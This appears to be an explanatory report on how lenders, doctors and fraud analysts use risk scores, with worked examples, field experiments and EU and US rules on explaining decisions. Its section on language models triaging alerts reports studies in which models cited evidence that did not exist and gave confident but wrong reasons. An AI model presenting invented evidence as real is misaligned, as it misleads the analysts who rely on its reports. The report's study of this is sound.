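An urgent alert is still likely to count as a device, since a doctor who has minutes to respond can't independently review the reasons for it. Sepsis alerts are the standard example. In 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine learning tool that estimates a patient's risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. By then, hundreds of US hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation.

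To meet the fourth condition, a developer should tell doctors in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendation and how well it did in testing. Doctors need most of this anyway to judge whether a 12% risk applies to a particular patient. But the FDA doesn't check the accuracy of software that falls outside the device rules, so the hospital has to check it.

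## What lenders need from a score

A lender uses its estimate of an applicant's risk to decide whether and how much to lend, what interest rate to charge, and how much money to set aside for losses. For these decisions, the lender needs a probability of default (the chance that the borrower will fail to repay as agreed within a stated period), not just a ranking of applicants by risk.

### The break-even probability

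Suppose a loan earns 800 if the borrower repays and costs 6,000 if the borrower defaults. Under the threshold formula given earlier, the break-even probability of default is 800 / 6,800, or 11.8%, and the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default is higher.

If a lender gains 800 when a loan is repaid and loses 6,000 when the borrower defaults, a borrower with an 8% risk of default brings an expected gain of 0.92 × 800 − 0.08 × 6,000, or 256. If the model estimates 8% but the true risk is 14%, the lender has an expected loss of 152.

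The interest rate depends on the same probability. To break even on borrowers with a 14% risk, the lender would have to earn 977 from each one who repays, compared with 522 at a risk of 8%. But a higher rate makes repayment harder and drives away safe borrowers who have better offers. The law may also cap the rate. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender whose rates regulators capped at 24%. The lender could no longer make up for high risks by charging more, which was one reason it brought back human loan officers in 2023.

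A lender that offers a credit line can also respond to risk by lowering the limit. Credit2B, which scores companies for the suppliers that sell to them on credit, starts with the limit it would recommend for a customer with a perfect score and reduces it according to the customer's actual score.

For the money set aside, the usual formula is

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed at default

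If the lender makes 1,000 of the loans above at an estimated risk of 8%, it will expect 80 defaults and set aside 480,000. If the true risk is 14%, it will lose 840,000.

As with a medical risk, the probability of default needs a time period. A borrower with a 3% risk of default in each year of a five-year loan has a 14% risk over the whole loan. The break-even probability of 11.8% lies between the two, so a lender that compared the wrong figure with it would make the wrong decision. Under international accounting rules, banks generally provide for the next 12 months of expected losses on a healthy loan, and for expected losses over its remaining life once the risk has risen significantly.

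"Default" also needs a definition. EU banking rules generally treat borrowers as in default when they are more than 90 days late on a significant debt. The Chinese company counts anyone more than 10 days late, so a lender that used the company's default rate without checking the definition would overestimate its losses.

### Automatic decisions and the band between them

Many lenders use two thresholds, like the payment system described earlier. The lender in the example might approve everyone with a risk below 8%, refuse everyone above 16% and send the rest to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications. The expected profit is zero at a risk of 11.8%, so a small piece of new information can change the decision. When the risk is 2%, the expected profit is 664, and an underwriter would have to find something serious to justify a refusal.

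HIIG's *Der Human in the Loop bei der automatisierten Kreditvergabe*, a case study by a Berlin research institute, describes how German banks use credit scores. Scores from outside credit bureaus feed into the bank's own traffic-light system. Green leads to approval and red to refusal, while yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who examines the finances and makes the final decision. The front-desk employee can see the score but has no discretion in clear cases. The employee mostly advises the customer, prevents mistakes on the form and passes on doubtful cases.

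The person who knows most about the applicant often has the least power over the decision, though there are sometimes ways around this. One adviser told HIIG about a mortgage for parents on parental leave that he had never expected to be approved. A colleague thought their situation made sense and told him to process the application by hand. HIIG's interviews don't establish how often such exceptions happen or whether the borrowers go on to repay.

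Most of the systems HIIG describes use fixed if-then rules, and banks mostly don't yet check creditworthiness with models that learn from data. An analyst may therefore be correcting an overly strict rule, which is easier than finding the errors in a good statistical model.

US banks call it a low-side override when someone approves an applicant whom the score would reject, and a high-side override when someone refuses an applicant whom the score would accept. A sensible policy sets out who may do each, up to what amount and for what reasons, and when a second person must agree. Practice varies a lot. Some of Credit2B's customers must follow its recommendation strictly, while others can depart from it a little, or further with a senior manager's approval.

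The lender can check its low-side overrides against repayments. Suppose underwriters approve 200 applicants with an estimated risk of 18%, and 20 of them default. The lender earns 144,000 from the rest and loses 120,000 on the defaults, so the overrides make a profit of 24,000. With so few cases, the underlying default rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%, so the profit may have been luck. High-side overrides are much harder to check, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender that looks only at the loans it made could therefore miss many unnecessary refusals.

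### Experiments with human discretion

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on discretion. It studied 428 Credit2B customers that sold goods to other firms on credit. Credit2B's neural network gave each buyer a score and a recommended credit limit. From the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers could also use a slider to raise or lower the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

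The suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, mostly through many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the control group. The improvement came from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The extra discretion made no clear difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media.

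Discretion made late payment worse where several suppliers were competing for the same buyer. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted this risk to win customers, since those with the slider had a 68% larger increase in sales orders, although the order figures came partly from buyers' own projections. The published version, Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports that suppliers with the slider had larger falls in credit risk and larger increases in orders.

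Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. "Late" meant that a payment was up to 30 days overdue, which is far milder than the defaults that worry a bank. Costello and colleagues hadn't registered the comparisons between types of borrower in advance, and one of the three researchers sits on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment is still good evidence that suppliers know useful things about obscure customers, perhaps because they deal with them every month.

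A larger experiment on car loans gave the opposite result. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large US lender that randomly assigned about 2 million applications to an automated system or a human underwriter. The applications led to about 140,000 loans. Compared with the loans underwritten by humans, the automated loans made 10.2% more profit, had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, and charged 0.44 percentage points more interest.

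A lender shouldn't assume that its staff are better at a case just because it is hard for the model. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on complex, risky ones. This counts against the usual argument for a middle band, which is that people should handle the difficult cases. It doesn't rule out a middle band, because the experiment compared people with full automation and didn't test underwriters who could see the system's recommendation.

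The underwriters' incentives were part of the problem. Lenders compete to buy these loans from car dealers. This lender required an exception and a higher rate for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter could make a risky borrower a more attractive offer just below that limit. The underwriters did especially badly on loans just below the limit. After three years, the default rate on automated loans in that range was 8 percentage points lower than on the underwriters' loans.

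The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment had dealt with their customers before, whereas car-loan underwriters mostly assess strangers from applications sent by dealers. That probably explains some of the difference between the two experiments' results.

Jansen and colleagues' results also come from fairly stable times. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human decisions on US car loans before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders automated many more decisions above certain credit scores, so the study compares borrowers just above and just below those scores. Before the pandemic, automated and human-approved loans performed about equally well. After it began, the automated loans defaulted more often. Human underwriters had responded to the pandemic by approving smaller loans with shorter terms.

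This is some evidence that people cope better than a model when conditions no longer resemble its training data. It is weaker than a randomised experiment, and interest rates on automated loans also rose during the pandemic, which may have caused some of the defaults. However, lenders could move only a modest share of applications to human review, because their underwriters had little spare time and hiring more was slow.

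### When loan officers add information and when they add bias

Chen and colleagues studied the Chinese small-business lender to find out which officers' decisions improved on the model's recommendations. The model used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. An officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The sample covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

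| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount approved | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers approved 27% more credit than the model would have and earned about 9% more profit, though their changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The model's profit is hypothetical because it assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on its terms. Few borrowers ultimately failed to repay the principal, partly because the company pursued them hard, even contacting their relatives and business associates. The study therefore mostly measures how much officers lent and at what price, and provides little evidence on whether they could identify people who would never repay.

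Officers added more value when they recorded information that the model didn't have, such as the applicant's business prospects, whether relatives would help with repayment, or the explanation for a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. Each factor was associated with an improvement of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent.

Officers did worse when they came from the applicant's home town, had fallen behind their colleagues in loans approved, or had to rely on sales staff in remote areas, whom the company found hard to supervise. These factors were associated with losses of about 0.6% to 1%. Officers' decisions were also less profitable at the busiest hours and around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

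They also blame distrust of the model for some of the losses, but their measures of distrust are imprecise. One is whether the officer asked for financial facts that the model had already used, and an officer might do that just to check a suspicious figure.

In July 2024 the company began explicitly including default rates in its evaluations of officers. After that, officers' own information improved decisions more, and home-town ties and approval targets did less harm. The better incentives seem to have reduced favouritism, but the apparent effects of fatigue and distrust got worse.

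*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) is a field experiment on when evaluators are right to reject an algorithm's advice on loans. It varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues seldom found this when the AI was better than the human.

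Tian Lu, one of the three researchers, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a fairly small number of cases. The algorithm was already accurate, and disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when contradictions among its reasons led them to override it. Those who saw the reasons didn't disagree much more often, but they were right more often when they did. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

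*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a related experiment at an Asian microloan company. It found that evaluators did best with both plenty of information and the machine's explanations, and that this combination also reduced gender bias. Wang and colleagues found that when the loan officer and the algorithm judged loans in different ways, they disagreed more, but the final decisions were no better.

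These results suggest that a lender should ask an officer who overrides the score to state a fact that the score left out. A colleague can verify a reason such as "Applicant has signed a new supply contract", and an auditor can later compare it with repayments. "Seems reliable" could reflect good judgement or a home-town tie. None of these studies varied how well calibrated the score was, but Nizri and colleagues did so in a loan-approval experiment discussed later.

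### Thin credit files

A credit file is thin when it contains few past debts and repayments. Young people, recent immigrants and people who have mostly used cash often have thin files. A model has little data to distinguish them, so it tends to give them similar scores even if their real risks differ a lot.

Suppose two groups have the same mix of borrowers, half with a 4% risk of default and half with a 20% risk. One group has full credit files, so the model can tell the two halves apart. The lender approves the safer half and expects to earn 528 on each loan. The other group has thin files, so the model gives everyone the average risk of 12%. The lender refuses them all because the break-even probability is 11.8%. The groups are equally creditworthy and the scores are calibrated in both, but half the borrowers with full files get loans and none of those with thin files do.

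Thin files can also make a lender too generous. If the riskier half had an 18% risk, everyone with a thin file would get a score of 11%, and the lender would approve them all, including people it should refuse.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups. The main cause was the limited information in those groups' credit reports. The design of the scoring model, such as its inability to use a protected characteristic like race, mattered less. In a simulation of the US mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone removed about half the disparity in approval rates.

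If missing data is the main cause, recalibrating the scores or fitting a separate model to each group will achieve little. Records of rent payments or bank transactions might help more, if they predict repayment. A loan officer could also collect information by talking to the applicant, but the experiments on trade credit and car loans gave opposite results on whether this improves the decision. An applicant who is refused cannot use the loan to build a credit history, so the file may still be thin at the next application.

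### The reasons an applicant is owed

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a consumer's application to send an adverse-action notice, usually within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. "You did not reach our required score" is not a sufficient reason. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and explain how to get a copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

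With a simple points system, a lender can easily find the reasons for refusing an applicant. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for length of credit history, 30 for card balances and 55 for income, while applicants who just pass get 45, 40 and 50 on average. The main reason for the refusal is the short history, followed by the high balances. In a machine learning model, the effect of one feature can depend on many others, so engineers have to estimate how much each contributed. Different methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

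The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use a complex algorithm as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons for denying credit. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't just tick the nearest item on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars interpret existing law, so lenders would still owe specific reasons if the bureau withdrew both.

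This duty also applies when a person makes the decision. The official commentary on the rules covers applications that fall into a "gray band" between automatic approval and refusal. If an employee assesses and refuses one of these, the reasons given must come from both the scoring system and the employee's assessment. So an underwriter who refuses someone mainly because of the score can't give only their own reasons.

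In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from data protection law. The leading case is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's Court of Justice considered what the customer was entitled to know.

According to a press release from the EU's top court, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of an automated credit decision must let the person understand and challenge it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles" in a way that shows which personal data it used. Handing over a complicated formula would not satisfy the court. The court suggested that a firm could explain how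 different data would have changed the result, for instance that the applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

If a firm withholds information from an applicant by calling its method a trade secret, it must still give that information to a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's.

### When a person only signs the refusal

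In case C-634/21, a woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions, didn't apply to its scores because a bank employee makes the decision after seeing them.

The court rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection. The bureau could say it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it hadn't made.

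The EU court's ruling leaves open how much reliance counts as "strong" and sets no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the court relied on the referring German court's statement that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The rate at which an employee agrees with a score doesn't by itself show whether the employee reviewed the applications carefully. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 applicants with low scores and refuses 980. The employee may have clicked "refuse" each time without reading the file, or the score may be good and a careful review may have found only 20 exceptions. To find out which happened, a regulator would have to check how long the employee spent on each file, what information was available beyond the score, and whether the employee had the authority to approve the loan.

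By these tests, the risk analyst who handles yellow cases in HIIG's study looks like a real decision-maker, but the front-desk employee who passes on a red result does not, because that employee cannot change it. The bank's system may consist of simple rules, but Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, not only machine learning.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers lenders that use automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness. The consumer can ask for a person to intervene, explain the assessment and review the decision. This applies even if an employee took part in the original decision, so a bank gains less from having an employee sign off as a formality. It will need somebody who can explain the score and has the power to approve the loan.

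## What fraud analysts need from a score

Fraud analysts usually have more alerts than they can review, so they first need to know which order to review them in. A score can provide that order, but ranking alerts by the probability of fraud alone often gives the wrong one.

### From a payment to an alert

When someone pays at an online shop, a model scores the payment within milliseconds. The system can then approve the payment, block it, ask the customer for further proof of identity, or hold the payment and alert an analyst. Asking for proof, such as approval in a banking app, is cheap and stops a thief who has only the card number. However, some honest customers give up at this step, and it does little against a fraudster who has talked the customer into making the payment. EU rules let payment firms skip this step for low-risk card payments if their fraud rates are no higher than 0.13%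 for payments of up to €100 and 0.01% for payments of up to €500.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer divides decisions between a model and its fraud analysts. The model gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases that score below 500, which make up 82% of the total, and rejects the 3% that score above 617. The rest go to analysts, along with a few that the retailer's own rules pick out. An analyst sees the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history, and can approve the purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. About 15% of the purchases that Amarasinghe and colleagues drew from the analysts' queue were fraudulent.

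Money-laundering alerts take much longer to review because the account holder usually did make the payments, and the bank has to work out whether the money came from crime. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes how software flags unusual activity and compliance officers examine it. If they find no innocent explanation, the bank reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects such reports. At large banks, one analyst often closes the obvious false alarms and an investigator spends hours or days on the rest. A US bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects the suspicious facts.

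A payment analyst with a minute per case mostly needs the right case at the top of the list. A money-laundering investigator also needs the facts behind the score, such as a dormant account suddenly receiving money from 14 strangers, because the investigator has to explain in a report what was suspicious.

### Ranking by expected loss

Suppose two payments are waiting for review, one for 20 with a 90% probability of fraud and the other for 4,000 with a 5% probability. An analyst who works in order of probability will open the small one first. But the expected loss, the probability multiplied by the amount, is 18 for the small payment and 200 for the large one.

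This ranking needs accurate probabilities, as does a threshold that varies with the amount. If the large payment's true probability of fraud were 0.4%, its expected loss would be 16 and it should rank second.

Expected loss is also more than a review can save, because analysts miss some frauds, block some honest customers and have to be paid. If a payment goes through unless someone reviews it, then

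value of a review = p × s × L − (1 − p) × f × H − c

Here p is the probability of fraud, s is the chance that the analyst stops a fraudulent payment, and L is the loss if nobody stops it. The chance that the analyst blocks an honest payment is f, the harm from doing so is H, and the cost of the analyst's time is c.

Suppose the analyst stops 50% of frauds and blocks 12% of honest payments, roughly as professionals did in one of the experiments below. A review costs 5, and wrongly blocking the customer costs 10 for the small payment and 400 for the large one. Reviewing the small payment is then worth about 4, and reviewing the large one about 49.

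The small payment hardly needs an analyst, because blocking it automatically would prevent an expected loss of 18 and cause an expected harm of 1 to an honest customer. Blocking the large payment automatically would be a mistake, since it would prevent an expected loss of 200 at an expected cost of 380. Analysts are most useful for cases like this, in which a lot of money is at stake and neither automatic decision is good. But if wrongly blocking the large payment cost more than about 830, this analyst's errors would make the review worse than letting the payment through.

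A team may not know in advance how many cases it will have time to review. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that the best order is still from the highest expected payoff to the lowest. Suppose reviewing a large payment has an expected payoff of 49 and reviewing a small one has an expected payoff of 4. The team is certain to review the first case in the queue and has a 60% chance of reaching the second. Putting the large payment first gives a total expected payoff of 49 + 0.6 × 4, or about 51. Putting the small one first gives 4 + 0.6 × 49, or about 33. The same comparison works for any two cases in a longer queue, so moving a case ahead of one with a higher expected payoff never helps.

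Vanderschueren and colleagues also object that fraud models are usually trained to give cases nobody will ever review as much weight as those near the top of the list. They instead trained models to get the top of the list right, and report higher expected profits on data from several industries.

### When capacity sets the threshold

Suppose a team has 1,000 alerts today and time for 200 reviews. It should sort the alerts by the value of reviewing each one and work down the list, so the alert in 200th place sets the threshold. The costs of errors might justify reviewing 600 alerts, but the team will still stop at 200. If there are 1,500 alerts tomorrow, the threshold will rise, although neither the model nor the costs have changed.

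Error costs still determine the order of the list, and they also show whether the team is too small. If reviewing the 201st alert would earn the firm 30 after paying for the analyst's time, the firm loses money by not having another analyst.

The firm also has to decide what happens to the other 800 alerts. Letting those payments through exposes it to fraud, and holding them until an analyst is free makes honest customers wait. This default may affect more customers than the analysts' decisions do.

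In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model used at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The model flags possible money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100. The bank raises an alert at a score of 0.8, which gave the best balance of precision and recall on past cases. In that test the model missed about one mule in five, but a lower threshold would have produced more alerts than the team could handle. The true share missed is probably different, because the test covered only cases that analysts had already reviewed.

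Limited analyst capacity can also rule out a system. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that an alert takes 20 minutes to review and that an analyst has six productive hours a day, which allows 18 alerts per analyst. With hypothetical transaction volumes, a machine learning model would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 14 analysts. A set of simple rules would raise about 533,000 and need nearly 30,000 analysts, so a bank using those rules could review only an arbitrary sample of the alerts.

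### Why fraud teams fix the false-positive rate

A fraud team comparing two models wants to know how much fraud each would catch for the same amount of work, so it might measure recall among the day's 200 highest-ranked payments. If 60 of model A's top 200 are fraudulent and 50 of model B's are, the team should prefer A. B could still have the higher AUC, because AUC also reflects how well a model orders the thousands of payments that nobody will review.

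Another common measure is recall, the share of frauds that a model catches, at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that it flags. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure on a synthetic dataset of bank account applications. When the model flags 5% of honest applicants, it catches 57.9% of fraudulent ones. If 1% of 10,000 applications were fraudulent, the model would catch about 58 frauds and flag 495 honest people.

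Analysts can fix the number of alerts to keep their workload constant, or fix the false-positive rate so that an honest customer's risk of being flagged stays the same. The false-positive rate also doesn't depend directly on how common fraud is, which makes months easier to compare. But a rate that suits account applications would produce far too many false alerts among card payments.

Alves and colleagues point out that limits on people's time apply to each day or shift, not to a whole month. A team that can review 6,000 cases in a month can still fall behind on the day of a big sale. Sharing alerts among analysts with different strengths is a separate problem.

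### Experiments with professional analysts

A score might also help an analyst decide a case after opening it. Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts at one online retailer led to different conclusions about whether it does.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that raised or lowered the score most. Three standard methods, TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, produced these lists. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with purchases that the analysts hadn't seen before and a design closer to their normal work. Both teams included researchers from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

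| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With LIME explanation | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 11.6% |

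In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions.

The most important change was probably the share of fraud. Jesus and colleagues chose purchases so that half were fraudulent, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual rate of 15%. Analysts used to approving most purchases will miss a lot of fraud when half the cases are fraudulent. The score would also have greatly understated the risk, since a purchase with a 15% probability of fraud in the normal queue would have a 50% probability in the artificial one.

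Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured success in money. They assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value and that rejecting an honest one costs 0.8 times its value, mostly because the customer may shop elsewhere. By this measure, the score made no clear difference to the quality of decisions. With the score, analysts rejected fewer honest customers, but they still missed about half of the fraud, and missing fraud costs more than rejecting an honest purchase. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any of these conditions. But if fraudulent and honest purchases had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of revenue, compared with 8.9% for analysts who saw the score.

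Analysts escalated 2.2% of purchases when they saw the score, down from 5.9%. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten extra minutes for each escalation, so this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. The gain therefore depends on how long a senior analyst really takes to review an escalated case.

The 2022 experiment also included fake explanations, which listed randomly chosen or irrelevant features. The analysts did about as well with these as with real ones. But real explanations made them feel more certain. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest losses in the table. A firm that picks the explanation method its analysts like best could easily pick one that doesn't help.

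Three analysts is a very small sample, even if they were the retailer's whole team. In both experiments they saw the details first, the score second and the explanations last, so practice may explain some of the increase in speed, but not why they slowed down again in 2022 when the explanations appeared. Unlike in their normal work, the analysts got no feedback on their mistakes. The experiments also cover only purchases the model was unsure about. They provide reasonable evidence that a score saves time, but little evidence that lists of features help.

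### How many money-laundering alerts are false?

Software companies often claim that 90% or 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, usually without publishing any data. Better figures are scarce and measure different things.

The Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, reported in 2018 that a sample of its members had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, although several alerts can lead to the same report. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that the authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports they received.

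Neither figure is an actual count of false positives. A report only records a suspicion, and the police may ignore a good one because they lack staff. An analyst who closes an alert may also be wrong. Banks seldom find out whether an alert was correct, so learning from experience is much harder than in card fraud, where customers complain.

The figures from OCBC are more recent and far better. Under the bank's old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of mule alerts. In a month of live use, they confirmed 89% of the new model's alerts. According to Zhang and colleagues, alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, which implies confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

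This was a before-and-after comparison at one bank, and the published numbers are not fully consistent, since elsewhere the paper says analysts reviewed 100 cases a week. The analysts' own verdicts also determined what counted as a success. They had seen the model's score and a written explanation, so they may have confirmed more alerts partly because they trusted the model. Still, a 95% false-alarm rate clearly isn't inevitable, especially for a bank that looks for one type of crime and raises only as many alerts as it can investigate.

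### Language models that triage alerts

Banks and researchers are testing whether language models can do some of the analyst's work. So far, the evidence supports using them to gather and summarise facts more than to make the decision.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) had a language model investigate simulated payments that an ordinary classifier was uncertain about. The model could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and reasons, related accounts and similar past cases. It was right 65.0% of the time, while applying a threshold to the classifier's score was right 71.7% of the time. When the two disagreed, the language model was usually wrong but always gave a coherent reason. A busy analyst would probably find these mistakes hard to spot.

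Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, got a similar result on synthetic money-laundering alerts. A language model given only the alert and some transactions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.41. Two ordinary machine learning models scored 0.51 and 0.56. About 38% of the evidence the language model cited did not exist. Retrieving customer records, bank policies and past cases raised its F1 to 0.59, and also checking whether the decision changed sensibly after an important fact changed raised it to 0.62. The paper makes a good case for supplying evidence and checking how the model uses it, but doesn't show that this works on a real bank's alerts.

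Sanctions screening is a narrower task, in which banks compare customers' names with official lists of people they must not deal with. Most matches are false. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested three open language models on synthetic customers, using real UK and EU lists. A written policy let the models dismiss a match only if the customer's date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the two names were different names rather than different spellings of the same one.

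A simple rule that checked dates of birth sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a senior investigator. The language models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But they cleared about 2% of the listed people whose names had raised an alert, and each of these mistakes could put a bank in breach of the law.

Huyut had registered a safety test in advance, which allowed a model to miss at most slightly more listed people than the rule did. All three models passed. He then found an error in the data for 21 customers. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed. He concludes that a bank should use such models only after a fixed check on dates, and should send every doubtful name to an investigator. No human analysts took the test, so it doesn't show whether people would have missed fewer.

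The largest group of missed people never reached the language models because the name search didn't raise an alert for them. The search failed to find 31% of listed people whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling, and better triage can't correct this.

Language models can also write the explanation and leave the decision to the analyst. At OCBC, a language model turns the ten features that most affected the score into a short list of warning signs. Analysts said the list made alerts easier to assess than charts of the same features did. Before choosing a model, the bank had evaluators rate three on 20 confirmed cases. The best scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Errors across the three models included overstating a feature's effect tenfold.

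In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated a system's drafts of suspicious activity reports. They judged the drafts to be 70% complete on average and estimated that working from them took 61% less time. Nobody appears to have timed the work. An investigator still has to check each fact and find the missing 30%.

### The cost to people wrongly flagged

A false alert takes up a few minutes or hours of an analyst's time, and it may harm the person flagged much more. A blocked card payment is usually a nuisance that ends when the customer confirms the purchase, but a bank that suspects money laundering can freeze the account. In the UK, a bank that asks the authorities for consent to carry out a suspicious transaction may wait seven working days for an answer, and another 31 days if the authorities refuse.

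A bank often can't tell a customer why it suspects them. US law forbids banks from revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report, and UK law makes it an offence to reveal one if this is likely to harm an investigation. A customer under suspicion may therefore not know that there is a mistake to correct, whereas a refused borrower can learn the reasons and correct one.

Banks can also close the account. In 2023, Ron Lieber and Tara Siegel Bernard of the *New York Times* described US customers whose banks had dropped them without a useful explanation. Some waited weeks for their money or couldn't pay bills on time, and small businesses struggled to pay their staff. Losing a customer who earns it little may cost the bank less than investigating several more alerts. H in the formula for the value of a review will therefore be far too low if it includes only the bank's losses.

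UK rules that took effect in April 2026 require banks to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before they close newly opened accounts. The rules make exceptions for suspected serious crime, so people wrongly flagged for money laundering may benefit least. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

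An acceptable overall error rate can hide a much higher one for some customers. Alves and colleagues found that models trained on their account-opening data wrongly flagged applicants aged 50 and over more often than younger ones. If a fifth of honest applicants were 50 or over, for example, an overall false-positive rate of 5% could mean 4% for younger people and 9% for older ones. At OCBC, age influenced the mule model's scores more than any other feature, and older customers tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. That could be true, but the 89% confirmation rate doesn't show whether the remaining 11% were mostly older customers.

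### Welfare investigations and Amsterdam's Smart Check

A government that flags people for benefit fraud can harm them even more, because they may depend on the money for food and rent and can't switch to another provider. The errors of Michigan's unemployment system, described earlier, are an extreme example. In the UK, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained figures in 2024 on an algorithm that selected housing benefit claims for review. About two-thirds of the claims the algorithm had marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, so more than 200,000 people went through unnecessary reviews.

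Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project and published their findings in 2025. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. A caseworker would still investigate each flagged application.

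Although the model didn't use nationality, in tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, presumably because other features were related to nationality. The city reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap, and in 2023 it tried the model on about 1,600 real applications.

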